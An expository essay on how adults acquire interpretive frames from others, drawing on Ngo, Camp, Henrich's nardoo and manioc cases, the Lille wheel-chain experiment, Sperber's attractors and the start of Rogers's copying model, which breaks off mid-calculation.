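# Cultural learning: how adults acquire frames from other people and judge whom to trust

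## Frames and cultural learning

Cultural learning is the learning of practices, concepts and ways of thinking that a group passes on and adds to over time. People learn languages, recipes and trades this way. They also learn frames, which are connected sets of concepts, assumptions, habits of attention and values that people use to interpret a subject. Economists and biologists, for example, each have a characteristic way of seeing a problem, which most of them learned at least partly from others.

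A builder, an estate agent and a city planner who all know the same house well notice different things about it. The builder sees which walls carry the load, a lintel that has begun to sag and the age of the wiring. The agent sees three bedrooms, a garden that gets the afternoon sun and a street where prices have been rising. The planner sees one household on a plot that could hold six, and a front hedge where a bus lane might go. If they all read the same survey of the house, they would probably agree with every line, but they would read different lines first, draw different conclusions and want different things done. All three would recognise a window, but the builder would see a gap with weight above it, the agent a source of light, and the planner a view into the neighbour's kitchen.

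### Ngo's account of frames

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a series of essays on frames. The first, *Meta-rationality and frames* (Ngo, 2023), defines a frame "very roughly" as a cluster of mental entities and processes that tend to be active together. These include concepts and beliefs, but also instincts, habits, skills, desires and values. His examples include environmentalism, Darwinism, stoicism, patriotism and the rule of thumb "move as fast as possible". A cluster can be more or less of a frame, and frames can contain smaller frames. For example, the concepts of voltage, current and resistance form a cluster within a larger one that includes knowing how to design a circuit. That cluster is part of a still larger one that includes the general idea that the world has mechanisms one can work out.

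On this account, a frame determines what its holder treats as relevant. Anyone entering a situation has to know what to attend to, how to interpret it and what they could do about it, and they mostly manage this without reasoning it through. Ngo compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Once a viewer sees the duck, two long shapes become a bill, and the viewer interprets the rest of the picture to match. The comparison partly explains his choice of the word "frame", which also recalls the "frame problem" in artificial intelligence, the problem of specifying which things an action affects and which it leaves alone without listing everything in the world. Ngo also considered "worldview" and "ideology", but thought they were too large, since most people hold only a handful. "Lens" suggested only interpretation, "cultural complex" suggested something purely cultural, and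 "memeplex" (a bundle of ideas that spread together) was his second choice.

The first essays appeared in July 2023. Ngo wrote the part on how people acquire and improve frames, which bears most directly on cultural learning, that same year but published it later. He added a note that he still broadly stood by the ideas, though not necessarily by each claim, and that his more recent thinking aims to be more precise and no longer uses the word "frame" much.

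### Why frames are not propositions or rival hypotheses

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, usually deals with propositions, which are statements such as "there is a red car in the garage" that are either true or false. Ngo argues that frames don't fit this model. Darwin's original theory of evolution had gaps and mistakes, but it was far better than anything else in its field, so calling the whole theory "false" would be accurate but unhelpful. Newtonian mechanics is less true than relativity but accurate enough that engineers still use it, while Aristotle's physics is too inaccurate for building bridges. It is more useful to say how nearly right such frames are, and for which purposes.

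Instead of judging frames true or false, one could assign them probabilities. This is the Bayesian approach, in which a reasoner spreads belief over a set of hypotheses and updates it as evidence arrives. But the hypotheses have to be mutually exclusive. If exactly one is true, their probabilities add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Frames overlap, so a physicist's and a biologist's ways of thinking about the body can both be mostly right, and growing more confident in one is no reason to grow less confident in the other. They may still conflict in some cases. Ngo tentatively gives the example of weight loss, where "calories in equals calories out" is sound physics but may be a poor guide to dieting.

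A Bayesian can answer this by making the hypotheses about where each model applies, such as "the flat map is good enough for this walk" or "the flat map is good enough for this flight". These are ordinary propositions, so they can have probabilities. Ngo's provisional response to a suggestion of this kind was that a concept seldom simply applies or fails to apply, because its properties fit a given thing more or less well. That seems right about many concepts, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian answer fails, because a person can still be more or less sure that a concept fits well enough for a given purpose. The harder problem is that people using different frames often make predictions about different things, so there is no common list of questions on which to compare the frames.

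### Camp's stricter vocabulary

In ordinary talk, "framing" often refers only to someone's choice of words. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, uses "frame" in a similar way. For her, a frame is a vehicle for expressing a perspective, such as a metaphor, slogan, diagram, cartoon or telling detail. Calling a new colleague "a bulldozer" is one example. A perspective, in her account, is an open-ended disposition to notice certain things, explain them in certain ways and respond accordingly. When people apply a perspective to a particular subject, they form what Camp calls a characterization, an intuitive picture of that subject that mixes facts with images and feelings.

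Camp distinguishes the prominent features of a characterization from the central ones. Prominent features are those a person notices first and recalls fastest. A feature can be prominent because it helps with sorting, as the shape of a snake's pupils helps someone tell whether the snake is poisonous, or because it stands out strongly from its background. Central features explain many of the others. A rough test of centrality is how much of the whole picture a person would have to revise on learning that the subject lacked the feature. A feature can be prominent without being central, as in Camp's example of Barack Obama's ears, which may be prominent in someone's picture of him while explaining nothing about him.

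The distinction between prominence and centrality also applies to the house. To the agent, a new front door might be prominent but not central. To the planner, the size of the plot is central, though it may not be visible from the street. Changing the weight of one feature can change the weights of many others. Someone who learns that the sagging lintel comes from subsidence will also see the crack over the stairs, the sticking door and the low asking price differently.

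Ngo's notion of a frame is therefore closer to what Camp calls a perspective, together with the characterizations it produces. The definition at the start of this section uses this wider sense. The difference matters for claims about learning because people can pick up a slogan in a second, but a disposition takes longer to acquire. For example, someone can repeat "follow the money" and still not notice who is paying for what.

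### Beliefs, concepts and paradigms

Frames in the wide sense contain beliefs, but a person can have the beliefs without the frame or the frame without the beliefs. Camp observes that people often see someone through a stereotype they reject. Conversely, a student may accept that a scientific model is correct but be unable to think with it, which she says is especially noticeable on first meeting idealized models such as Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use for particle interactions. She also points to religion. In a 2008 survey by the Pew Research Center, 51% of American evangelicals said that belief in other religions can lead to eternal life, a view that 95% of evangelical leaders in a later Pew survey called incompatible with being a good evangelical. Camp thinks the dissenters remain evangelicals because they notice, care about and explain much of the world as their more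 orthodox fellows do. The figures alone establish only the disagreement over doctrine, and family habit or loyalty to a church could also explain why the dissenters remain.

Concepts, as Camp and most philosophers use the term, are abilities to pick out the same thing again in different circumstances. They have to be stable, or nobody could change their mind about anything. Someone who stops believing that the house is damp must still mean the same house and the same dampness as before. Different frames use the same concepts for different purposes. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores illustrated this in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with an invented exchange. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is chemically correct but useless to somebody who is thirsty.

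Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared achievements, standard problems and background assumptions within which a scientific community works until too many anomalies accumulate and a new paradigm replaces the old one. Ngo counts scientific paradigms as frames, but most frames are smaller in scope. A paradigm belongs to a community and usually has no rivals in a mature science, whereas a frame can belong to one person and concern something as small as how to pack a car. One person also holds many frames without ever having tried to reconcile them. Ngo's examples include scientists who keep their religion and their science separate, and convinced utilitarians who still feel compelled to help the people near them even though it is less efficient.

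*In-frame vs out-of-frame critique* (Raymond Douglas and owencb, 2026) uses "frame" with a different emphasis, to mean the goals and assumptions within which a person or organisation operates. An in-frame critique accepts these, as when someone tells a builder that the new lintel is too thin for the load. An out-of-frame critique questions them, as when someone tells the builder that the house ought to make way for flats. Douglas and owencb think in-frame criticism often takes the critic more work and is easier for the recipient to absorb, while out-of-frame criticism can feel like an obstruction but is sometimes the only way to find a blind spot. Habits of attention have little place in this account, though many blind spots presumably come from them.

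### Does anyone need the word?

In a comment on Ngo's essays, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that "frames" is a new label for an existing idea, the hierarchical generative models of predictive processing. This theory of how the brain works describes the mind as a hierarchy of models in which each level predicts the signals from the level below and receives only the errors in return. A strong expectation at the top can change how a person reads the signals at the bottom, which would account for the duck and the rabbit. The models overlap (a model of microeconomics and a model of Buddhist philosophy may share a part that deals with human desire), are never simply true or false, and guide action as well as belief. Kulveit concluded that anyone hoping to formalize frames should start with the existing mathematics.

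Ngo accepts that the equation might add rigour but doubts that it would keep what he cares about, above all the practical advice on how to think. He would rather be "approximately right than precisely wrong". In his exchange with Kulveit, he objected more specifically to how predictive processing treats a goal as a kind of prediction, in which a person expects not to be hungry and acts to make that come true. Suppose the person is alone in a desert without food. If they truly believed "I will not be hungry in ten hours", it would make sense to infer that rescue is on its way and take a nap. Nobody reasons this way, so Ngo concludes that the expectation is really a goal, and that calling it a belief hides a difference that matters for planning. He also suspects that the theory underrates reasoning, as when someone sitting in a dark room with no new input has an insight that rearranges much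 of what they know.

Kulveit partly agreed, saying that people run explicit reasoning on top of the predictive machinery and that a useful epistemology has to cover both. He thought evolution had fixed a few expectations about bodily signals such as hunger, and that people then learn which actions fit those expectations. That explains why people don't sit in dark rooms where every prediction comes true, but it is less clear whether it would stop the man in the desert from reasoning that he should take a nap.

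Ngo uses "frame" rather than the plainer word "model" because a typical model is purely descriptive, while the frames people find most compelling combine descriptive and evaluative claims that support each other. For example, someone who stops believing in a god will typically also drop the moral rules specific to that religion.

"Frame" may be just another name for the fact that people look at things in different ways. An abstraction should yield predictions or shorten descriptions, and this one may be too general to do either. The best reply comes more from Camp's work than from Ngo's. If a person can accept every statement in an expert's picture of a subject and still be unable to see the subject as the expert does, then there is something to learn beyond the statements, and it needs a name. "Hierarchical generative model" is too broad, because the lowest levels of such a hierarchy detect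 edges and contrasts, which nobody learns from a teacher. "Frame" is vaguer, but it is more useful for describing what people learn from each other.

### Individual, social and cultural learning

Individual learning is finding something out by one's own observation, trial or reasoning. Social learning is any learning influenced by other individuals or the things they have made, even when the learner copies no technique. In what biologists call local enhancement, for example, an animal goes to a spot because others are feeding there and then discovers for itself how to get at the food.

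Cultural learning is the part of social learning through which practices, concepts and frames pass down within a group and accumulate. Some other animals also have a form of it. Wolves learn hunting strategies from their packs and some dolphins pass on the use of tools, but humans accumulate far more.

The psychologists Michael Tomasello, Ann Kruger and Hilary Ratner drew the boundary more tightly in a 1993 paper called *Cultural Learning*. For them learning is cultural only when the learner takes the other person's point of view, so that one learns "through" another person as well as from them. They divided it into three kinds and tied each to a stage in a child's understanding of other minds:

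- In imitative learning the child reproduces what someone does with a grasp of what the person is trying to achieve. It begins at about nine months to a year.
- In instructed learning the child takes in a teacher's directions and later uses them to steer its own behaviour, talking itself through a task as the adult did. Tomasello and his colleagues placed this at about four, when children come to understand that others can hold false beliefs.
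- In collaborative learning, from about six, peers work out together something that none of them knew beforehand.

Their criterion is psychological, whereas the broader definition is based on what a group passes on and accumulates. Frames tend to satisfy both. An apprentice can copy a hand movement while understanding very little of the master's mind, but picking up the master's frame more or less means learning to see as the master does. Much adult learning of this sort is instruction through the writing of a teacher who is absent and perhaps long dead.

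### The thesis

Ngo claims that people get almost all their frames, except those acquired in early infancy, by watching others or absorbing existing knowledge, and rely rather little on their own experience. For complex frames in particular, he says that almost everyone is almost always using ones that came from the people around them, perhaps with small improvements.

Ngo thinks progress depends on people inventing frames, but he argues that few people do, and that even they use borrowed frames for most purposes. In his view, learners must actively seek out knowledge and judge whether to trust it. Sharpening a frame, unlike acquiring one, usually requires them to investigate the things it marks as uncertain.

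It is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that people learn almost all their frames from others. Frames nest inside one another and blend together, so there is no obvious way to count them. A nurse with twenty years on a ward has a feel for which patients are about to get worse. One could call this a frame she built herself from thousands of cases, which would count against the claim, or a refinement of one she learned in training, which would support it. Camp's distinction complicates the claim further, because the words people use to express a perspective nearly always come from others, but each person has to develop the disposition separately, partly through practice. The claim is easiest to test where one can compare what people work out unaided with what they do after contact with others.

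### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

If so much comes from other people, a great deal turns on how far to move on their word. Bayes' rule gives the standard answer for a single claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence, however vivid, does not help decide whether the claim is true.

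Suppose one in five houses on a street has damp, so the odds that any one of them has it are 1 to 4. A builder inspects one of the houses and reports damp. The builder reports damp in 80% of the houses that have it and, by mistake, in 10% of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which raises the probability of damp from 20% to about 67%.

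Suppose the buyer had asked only the seller's agent, who said that the house was dry. The agent says this of every dry house and of 90% of the damp ones, so the likelihood ratio for damp is 0.9, and the probability of damp falls only from 20% to about 18%. The buyer learns very little, even if the agent knows the house better than the builder does, because the agent would probably have said the same of a damp house.

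The same arithmetic explains why some disputes between frames persist no matter how much evidence accumulates. In Kulveit's example, the Soviet secret police arrest a man. An observer who thinks the regime is good infers that he was probably a traitor, while one who thinks it is a dictatorship infers that he was a dissident. Both expected arrests. If they expected them equally, each arrest has a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views, so further arrests will not bring those views closer together.

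## The argument that most frames come from other people

Because frames are so hard to count, the claim that people learn most of theirs from others rests on an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful frame rests on more experience than one life supplies.
2. Groups built such frames up over many generations.
3. People who have to do without the local inheritance do badly.
4. So people learned most of the frames they hold from others.

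The best-known evidence for the first three steps comes from Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology. In *The Secret of Our Success* he argues that humans spread across the world more because they can draw on what earlier generations worked out than because they are individually clever. His cases mostly concern food and tools. The fourth step depends on the separate question of whether they carry over to ways of seeing a problem, such as an economist's or a biologist's.

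### Burke, Wills and nardoo

In 1860 the Victorian Exploring Expedition set out from Melbourne under Robert O'Hara Burke to cross Australia from south to north. Burke and three companions travelled from Cooper Creek, in the desert, to the Gulf of Carpentaria, but one died on the way back. Burke, William John Wills and John King returned to Cooper Creek on 21 April 1861, the same day the party waiting for them there had left. The three men tried to reach the settlements of South Australia, but found no water and had to go back to the creek.

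The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers food. Wills wrote in his journal that on 7 May he and Burke met some people fishing, who took them to their camp and brought them fish and "a kind of bread which they call nardoo" until they could eat no more. Nardoo is a small fern that grows on mudflats after rain. When it dies, it leaves hard spore cases a few millimetres across on the dry mud. The explorers did not know what the bread came from. Three days later Wills looked for nardoo seed and reported that he could not find "a single tree of it". On 17 May King noticed the spore cases on the ground, and Wills thought the men could now support themselves until help came.

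They gathered the cases, pounded them and ate them. By 20 June the three of them were eating four or five pounds a day. The food satisfied their hunger, but they kept getting weaker. "I cannot understand this nardoo at all," Wills wrote that day. In his last entry, on 29 June, he gave his pulse as 48 and described his arms and legs as nearly skin and bone. He and Burke died soon afterwards. King joined a local band and lived with them until a relief party under Alfred Howitt found him in September.

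In 1994, J. W. Earl and B. V. McCleary argued in *Nature* that the men had beriberi, which results from a lack of vitamin B1. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys the vitamin. According to Henrich, local people prepared nardoo in ways that guarded against this. They rinsed the flour with plenty of water. They baked the cakes in direct contact with ash, which may break down the enzyme, and ate the gruel from mussel shells, which may keep the enzyme away from a substance it needs. The explorers had copied the pounding but not these other steps.

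The records support the outline of this story better than its details. On 3 June a man named Pitchery gave Wills a large bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water into a thin paste. This fits the idea that water mattered, but it means baking cannot have been essential. In 1894 a visitor to south-west Queensland described people pounding the spore cases, kneading the flour with water and baking the dough in ashes, but did not mention rinsing. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* adds that the traditional process only partly neutralises the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a very varied diet. So it is not clear which step protected them, or how much protection came from cooking and how much from other foods such as fish.

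The explorers were also in poor shape before they relied on nardoo. They had walked to the Gulf and back, and a fire had destroyed most of their clothes in a cold winter. On 7 June Wills noted that all three were very weak despite having plenty of fish. Beriberi may well have killed men who were already failing, and we cannot separate its effects from those of earlier hardship using the journal.

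In a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), the anthropologist Philip Clarke describes two other parties that fared better. Late in 1860 two of the expedition's men, Lyons and McPherson, got lost while carrying despatches to Burke. Their Aboriginal tracker, Dick, left them with local people, walked for eight days to Menindee because his horse was lame, and led a doctor back to them. The two men had lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. Howitt's relief party of twelve had two Aboriginal guides, ate succulent wild plants and largely escaped the illnesses that struck Burke's men, although it also travelled in a mild season.

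King seems to have survived because people who knew how to live there did the work for him. Women in the Yandruwandha band gave him nardoo every day, presumably ready to eat, and the men sometimes gave him fish. In return, he shot birds for them and treated a woman's injured arm. He may never have learned how to prepare nardoo safely. The case is therefore good evidence that people do badly when they are cut off from those who hold the local knowledge (step 3), but it is weaker evidence about learning. The explorers did learn from the Yandruwandha that nardoo was food, but knowing this without knowing how to prepare it safely may have been worse than not knowing it at all.

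Clarke's chapter also bears on the first two steps. In severe droughts, he writes, a group depended on its older members' memories to predict where it would find food and water. A twenty-year-old might never have seen a drought as bad as the one they had to survive. Drought is the clearest case for step 1, because some of the experience that matters comes too rarely for one person to collect. People also kept knowledge in songs and stories about ancestral beings, and one Yandruwandha tradition celebrated the creation of grindstones and the use of nardoo.

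### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties contain substances that release cyanide. A large dose makes people sick at once, while small doses over years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts a chapter in which Henrich discusses the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon. Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days, and then bake them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

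Most of the poison in cassava root is held in a compound called linamarin. When grating breaks the cells, an enzyme in the root splits the linamarin, and the product breaks down further into hydrogen cyanide, which escapes as a gas. According to the review *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, traditional fermentation removes more than 90% of the potential cyanide this way. Boiling a whole root is the obvious shortcut, but it probably disables the enzyme before it finishes splitting the linamarin. A European food-safety assessment, *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, estimates that half or more of the cyanide remains after boiling, steaming, baking or frying.

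Boiling removes the bitterness and prevents the immediate sickness. Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother decided that all this work was meant to remove the bitter taste. She could drop steps one at a time, find that a much shorter method gave roots that tasted fine, and have more time for her children. Years later her family would begin to fall ill, and she would have no reason to blame the manioc. Henrich calls the steps "causally opaque", meaning that people cannot easily work out what each one does. He concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

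The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Olivier Morin doubted that faith was needed. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they point out that the hard early steps have effects anyone can notice. The step that seems pointless, the two-day wait, takes little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether the wait affected the taste. She replied that it made the bread more like sourdough and gave it a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. A cook who wanted good bread would therefore have a reason to wait, even if she knew nothing about cyanide.

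Taste is also a fair guide to the poison in the raw root. In *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, researchers asked 28 farmers to judge the varieties they grew, then measured the cyanide in 492 roots. Varieties the farmers called "cool" averaged 29 milligrams per kilogram, and those they called "bitter" averaged 153. Tasting the tip of a root improved the farmers' predictions. But if boiling leaves half of the cyanide in an average bitter root, about 76 milligrams per kilogram remain, while the international limit for cassava flour is 10. Fresh root and flour are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to support Henrich's point that food can taste safe before it is safe.

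Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, in which case the taste would also be culturally inherited. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from various cultures to see whether most prefer the one that has stood. Whatever the result, the dispute is about why people keep up the practice. Both sides agree that one person would find it hard to work out the process, so steps 1 and 2 do not depend on blind faith.

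For step 3, the useful comparison is with places that got manioc without the long tradition of using it. Henrich reports no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning in American societies that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years. In Africa, where manioc arrived only a few centuries ago, epidemics of poisoning have occurred, especially in regions new to the crop. One online comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests that Tukanoans may have evolved to tolerate cyanide, and Henrich's comparison does not rule this out.

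People can also be poisoned by a food they know how to prepare safely. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post quoted the physician Hans Rosling, who traced an outbreak of paralysis in 1981 to unprocessed cassava. Everyone in the district knew that the roots needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed and the government was paying a record price for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all of theirs and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field.

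### A wheel that got faster

Step 2 requires some process by which a practice improves over generations, perhaps without anyone understanding it. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested for one in a 2019 experiment with students in Lille. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Every weight had 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 settings, and the task was to make the wheel roll down a one-metre slope as fast as possible. Two things affect its speed:

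- The closer the weights are to the axle, the easier it is to get the wheel spinning. In the language of physics, it has a lower moment of inertia.
- If the weights at the top and on the right sit further out than the others, the wheel's centre of mass shifts and it gets a better push at the start.

These pull against each other, since moving any weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to spin.

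Each student had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next student. There were 14 chains of five students. Part of each student's pay depended on how well their successor did. After the five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

The first students in the chains reached an average of 123.6 metres per hour on their last try. The fifth students reached 145.7, and the fastest possible wheel would have done about 154. The chains closed roughly seven-tenths of the gap, but average scores on the test hardly changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47. Random guessing would have earned about 3.3.

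In another 14 chains, the students also wrote their successor a theory, of up to 340 characters, about what made the wheel go faster. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 6 one that covered both, and 18 something irrelevant. Students with a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood inertia better than students with no theory, but they understood the centre of mass worse. Students with a theory about the centre of mass understood that better and inertia worse.

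This is probably because the theories narrowed what the students tried. Some students who had inherited no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood one factor better than the other. Because only two factors mattered, the gain on one cancelled the loss on the other. Derex and his colleagues expect the loss to be greater for something like a bow, where many factors matter.

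The experiment shows that a chain of people can improve a thing they do not understand. Its important limit as evidence for step 1 is that it did not test whether the chain does better than one persistent person. One person could easily make 25 tries in an afternoon, but nobody in the experiment got 25 tries alone.

Other researchers have questioned whether the students understood so little. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, and again the wheels got faster. They also scored the written theories from 0 to 4, and the scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but better scores on the test with pairs of wheels were not. They concluded that the test was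 flawed, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

Their own evidence has weaknesses too. The theories got worse in the fifth generation. The researchers attributed this to low motivation and left the generation out of that analysis. They also decided when to stop recruiting based on the results as they came in. Still, the students probably understood more than the 2019 test detected. That would match findings on Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania, who understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others and seem to settle some design choices by custom.

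### From practices to frames

Even if steps 1 to 3 hold for food and tools, the conclusion is about frames, which leaves two gaps in the argument. The first is between practices and frames, and the story of Burke and Wills helps with it. Wills had eaten nardoo bread and knew that bread comes from seed, so he went looking for a tree. Nardoo is a fern, and the plants had died and left their spore cases on the mud. Besides a recipe, the Yandruwandha knew what to look for and where. Wills's own frame led him to look too high.

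The 340-character theories are perhaps the closest thing to a frame in a laboratory. Students read in them which feature of the wheel mattered, and then explored accordingly. The experiment supports the idea that people can pick up habits of attention from others, but it also gives a reason to be wary of those habits.

Henrich describes an inherited interpretation that may have been both useful and false. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so hunters do best when they are unpredictable, but people are bad at being random on purpose. Henrich suggests that the cracks may have made the hunters' choices random. He thinks that if they had realised the cracks did not show where the caribou were, they would probably have gone back to their own hunches.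 The essay from the University of Notre Dame concludes more generally that cultural evolution favours practices that help a group survive, whether or not they are true, moral or pleasant.

Many frames in science and medicine rest on more experience than one person could have. A doctor who hears a cough and asks about smoking has a habit that depends on studies of tens of thousands of people over many years. A village doctor with a few hundred patients, most of whom smoked, would have had trouble noticing the connection. An economist who asks how a rent cap will affect the supply of flats also relies on other people's experience, although economists agree less about the answer.

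The other gap is that the argument covers only complex frames, while its conclusion is about most frames. One person can get enough experience in a lifetime to build a small frame, such as a way of packing a car. Step 1 is false of small frames, so the argument doesn't show where they come from. If each small frame counts as one frame, people might well have built most of their frames themselves. The argument therefore supports only the claim that most complex frames come from other people.

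### Infants and their starting concepts

One objection is that people do not start from nothing. Experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others suggest that infants a few months old already expect objects to go on existing when out of sight and not to pass through one another. These expectations are part of every frame people acquire later. The students in Lille also favoured sensible positions for the weights before they had inherited anything, though they could have learned this from experience or school.

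Richard Ngo's version of the thesis makes an exception for frames from early infancy, so the objection does not refute it. Infants also all start with roughly the same concepts, so those concepts cannot explain why a builder and a city planner see a house differently. Learning from others can even reverse an early reaction. Babies dislike the burn of chili peppers, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them regularly. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people come to enjoy them largely by reinterpreting the pain as pleasure or excitement. In the Mexican highlands, children make this change gradually and without pressure, because they want to be like the people they admire.

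### Practice and tacit skill

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can do it but cannot put it fully into words, and it can be learned only through practice. In the 1894 description of nardoo, the grinder holds a handful of spore cases in the left hand, lets a few fall by moving the little finger aside, and crushes them with one sharp blow from the stone in the right hand. Readers of this description know how the technique works, but almost none of them could do it at speed. Zwirner and Thornton (2015) note in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* that research on stone tools also points to the importance of individual practice in controlling a blow. Högberg and colleagues make a similar complaint about the wheel, which their participants adjusted through a computer and sometimes did not notice even when it was in front of them.

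This objection is partly right, and it fits Elisabeth Camp's point that a slogan is easier to pick up than the disposition behind it. Practice is individual learning, but a tradition usually selects what to practise. The grinder did not invent the stone, choose the fern or decide what good flour looks like, and without other people she would have had no reason to repeat that movement ten thousand times. This reply doesn't cover people like the experienced nurse, who may come to notice something that no teacher ever noticed. Other people can learn it from her only if she finds a way to point it out.

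### Rebuilding instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people rarely copy what they see and hear. They use it as evidence to construct something of their own, much as a person retelling a joke remembers the point and makes up the wording. Retellings tend to move towards versions that are easier to remember, more interesting or closer to what people already believe, which Sperber calls cultural attractors. If this is right, traditions may stay stable because of how minds work rather than because people copy faithfully, and the claim that people get their frames from others overstates what the others contribute.

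Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which the first person receives some material, the second receives the first person's version, and so on. Chains that start with different material should stay different if people copy faithfully, but drift towards the same few versions if people rebuild the material in ways that most minds share.

Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier used the method in 2015 to study bloodletting, which many unrelated societies have practised as a cure. They passed stories along chains of Americans, whose culture no longer uses bloodletting. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments, and in one experiment the tellers turned a story about an accidental cut into one about bloodletting. They added the cure themselves, which supports Sperber's view.

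The wheel experiment gives evidence for both sides. Students favoured a similar region for the centre of mass whether or not they inherited a theory, which looks like a shared tendency, but the theories still influenced them in different ways. Högberg and colleagues also noticed that in all three versions of the experiment, including one by a group in Lyon, people's first try was usually a little slower than the wheel they had inherited. Participants seem to have tried their own ideas before returning to what their predecessor had left them.

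Learners can rebuild simple things from very little. Zwirner and Thornton, who had people make baskets, suggest that someone who finds an abandoned tool next to leftover food could work out how its maker built it, though this becomes less plausible as the purpose of the steps becomes harder to see. Manioc is the difficult case for Sperber. Common sense leads to boiling the root, so if every generation rebuilt the process from its own idea of what the steps were for, somebody would sooner or later leave out the wait. Faithful copying could preserve the wait. Psychologists have found that children and adults copy steps with no visible purpose, even when they are alone and the experimenter has told them not to. Or people may keep the wait because of how the bread tastes, in which case the taste would be an attractor of the kind Sperber describes. Mercier and Morin's tasting experiment would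 help decide between these explanations.

People also need material to reconstruct a frame from. The Americans who turned a cut into a cure had heard a story about a cut. Wills could not reconstruct the Yandruwandha method, because he had seen the cake but apparently not how people made it. Sperber's theory changes the account of how a frame passes from one person to another, but it does not imply that the second person could have formed the frame without the first.

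### The version that survives

The argument supports the claim that hardly anyone would hold a complex frame without other people, who supply the concepts, the examples to practise on and the idea of what counts as doing well. This includes people who later improve the frame, since they start from what they were given. The argument does not show that people learn most of their frames from others if small frames count equally with complex ones, or that they usually copy frames exactly.

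The evidence most weakens Ngo's remark that such learning relies rather little on personal experience. The chains in Lille improved only because each student tried out five wheels, and the farmers who sorted cassava by taste did the tasting themselves. Even if personal experience contributes little of a frame's content, it may be how a learner comes to understand the frame or finds out that it does not fit.

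People also have a good deal of choice about whether to learn from others. Wills went to stay with the Yandruwandha in June to see what he could learn, while Burke had once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* attributes Burke's attitude to his discomfort at depending on people he thought inferior. The students who were improving a wheel could ignore their predecessor's settings, and often did at first. Henrich's example of the Tukanoan mother shows that ignoring what others do can be a mistake. How often copying is the better choice depends on how hard it is to find out for oneself.

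Accepting a practice without knowing the reasons for it is therefore not always foolish, although John Stuart Mill considered a belief held this way a dead dogma. It becomes a problem when conditions change. A cook who knows only that the dough must stand for two days is safe as long as she uses the same roots and method. If she moves somewhere with different roots, or has to feed her family tonight, she cannot tell which steps she can safely change.

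## When copying others beats learning alone

A Tukanoan mother tempted to shorten the manioc process would do better to copy her neighbours. Copying works well for manioc because its chemistry stays the same, so a method that was safe five hundred years ago is still safe today. But where the world changes, copiers can end up with outdated methods. The anthropologist Alan Rogers built a small mathematical model of this trade-off in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), and researchers on cultural evolution still use and debate it.

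### Rogers's model

Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, in which some individuals learn alone and others copy a random member of the previous generation. A fishing village can illustrate his assumptions. Each season, all the fish are in one of many bays. Villagers who fish there earn b, and the others earn nothing. Learners always find the fish, but searching costs them c. Copiers have no search cost and go where a randomly chosen villager fished last season. Between seasons, the fish move with probability u to a bay where nobody fished last season.

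A copier therefore succeeds only if the fish have stayed put and the villager they copied was in the right bay. Let p be the share of villagers who copy and q the share who are in the right bay. The learners, who make up 1 − p of the village, are all in the right bay, and each copier is there with probability (1 − u)q. Once the shares settle down,

q = (1 − p) + p(1 − u)q

and solving for q gives

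q = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

A learner earns b − c whatever the others do, while a copier earns b(1 − u)q, which falls as more people copy. Take b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, so that a learner always earns 0.6:

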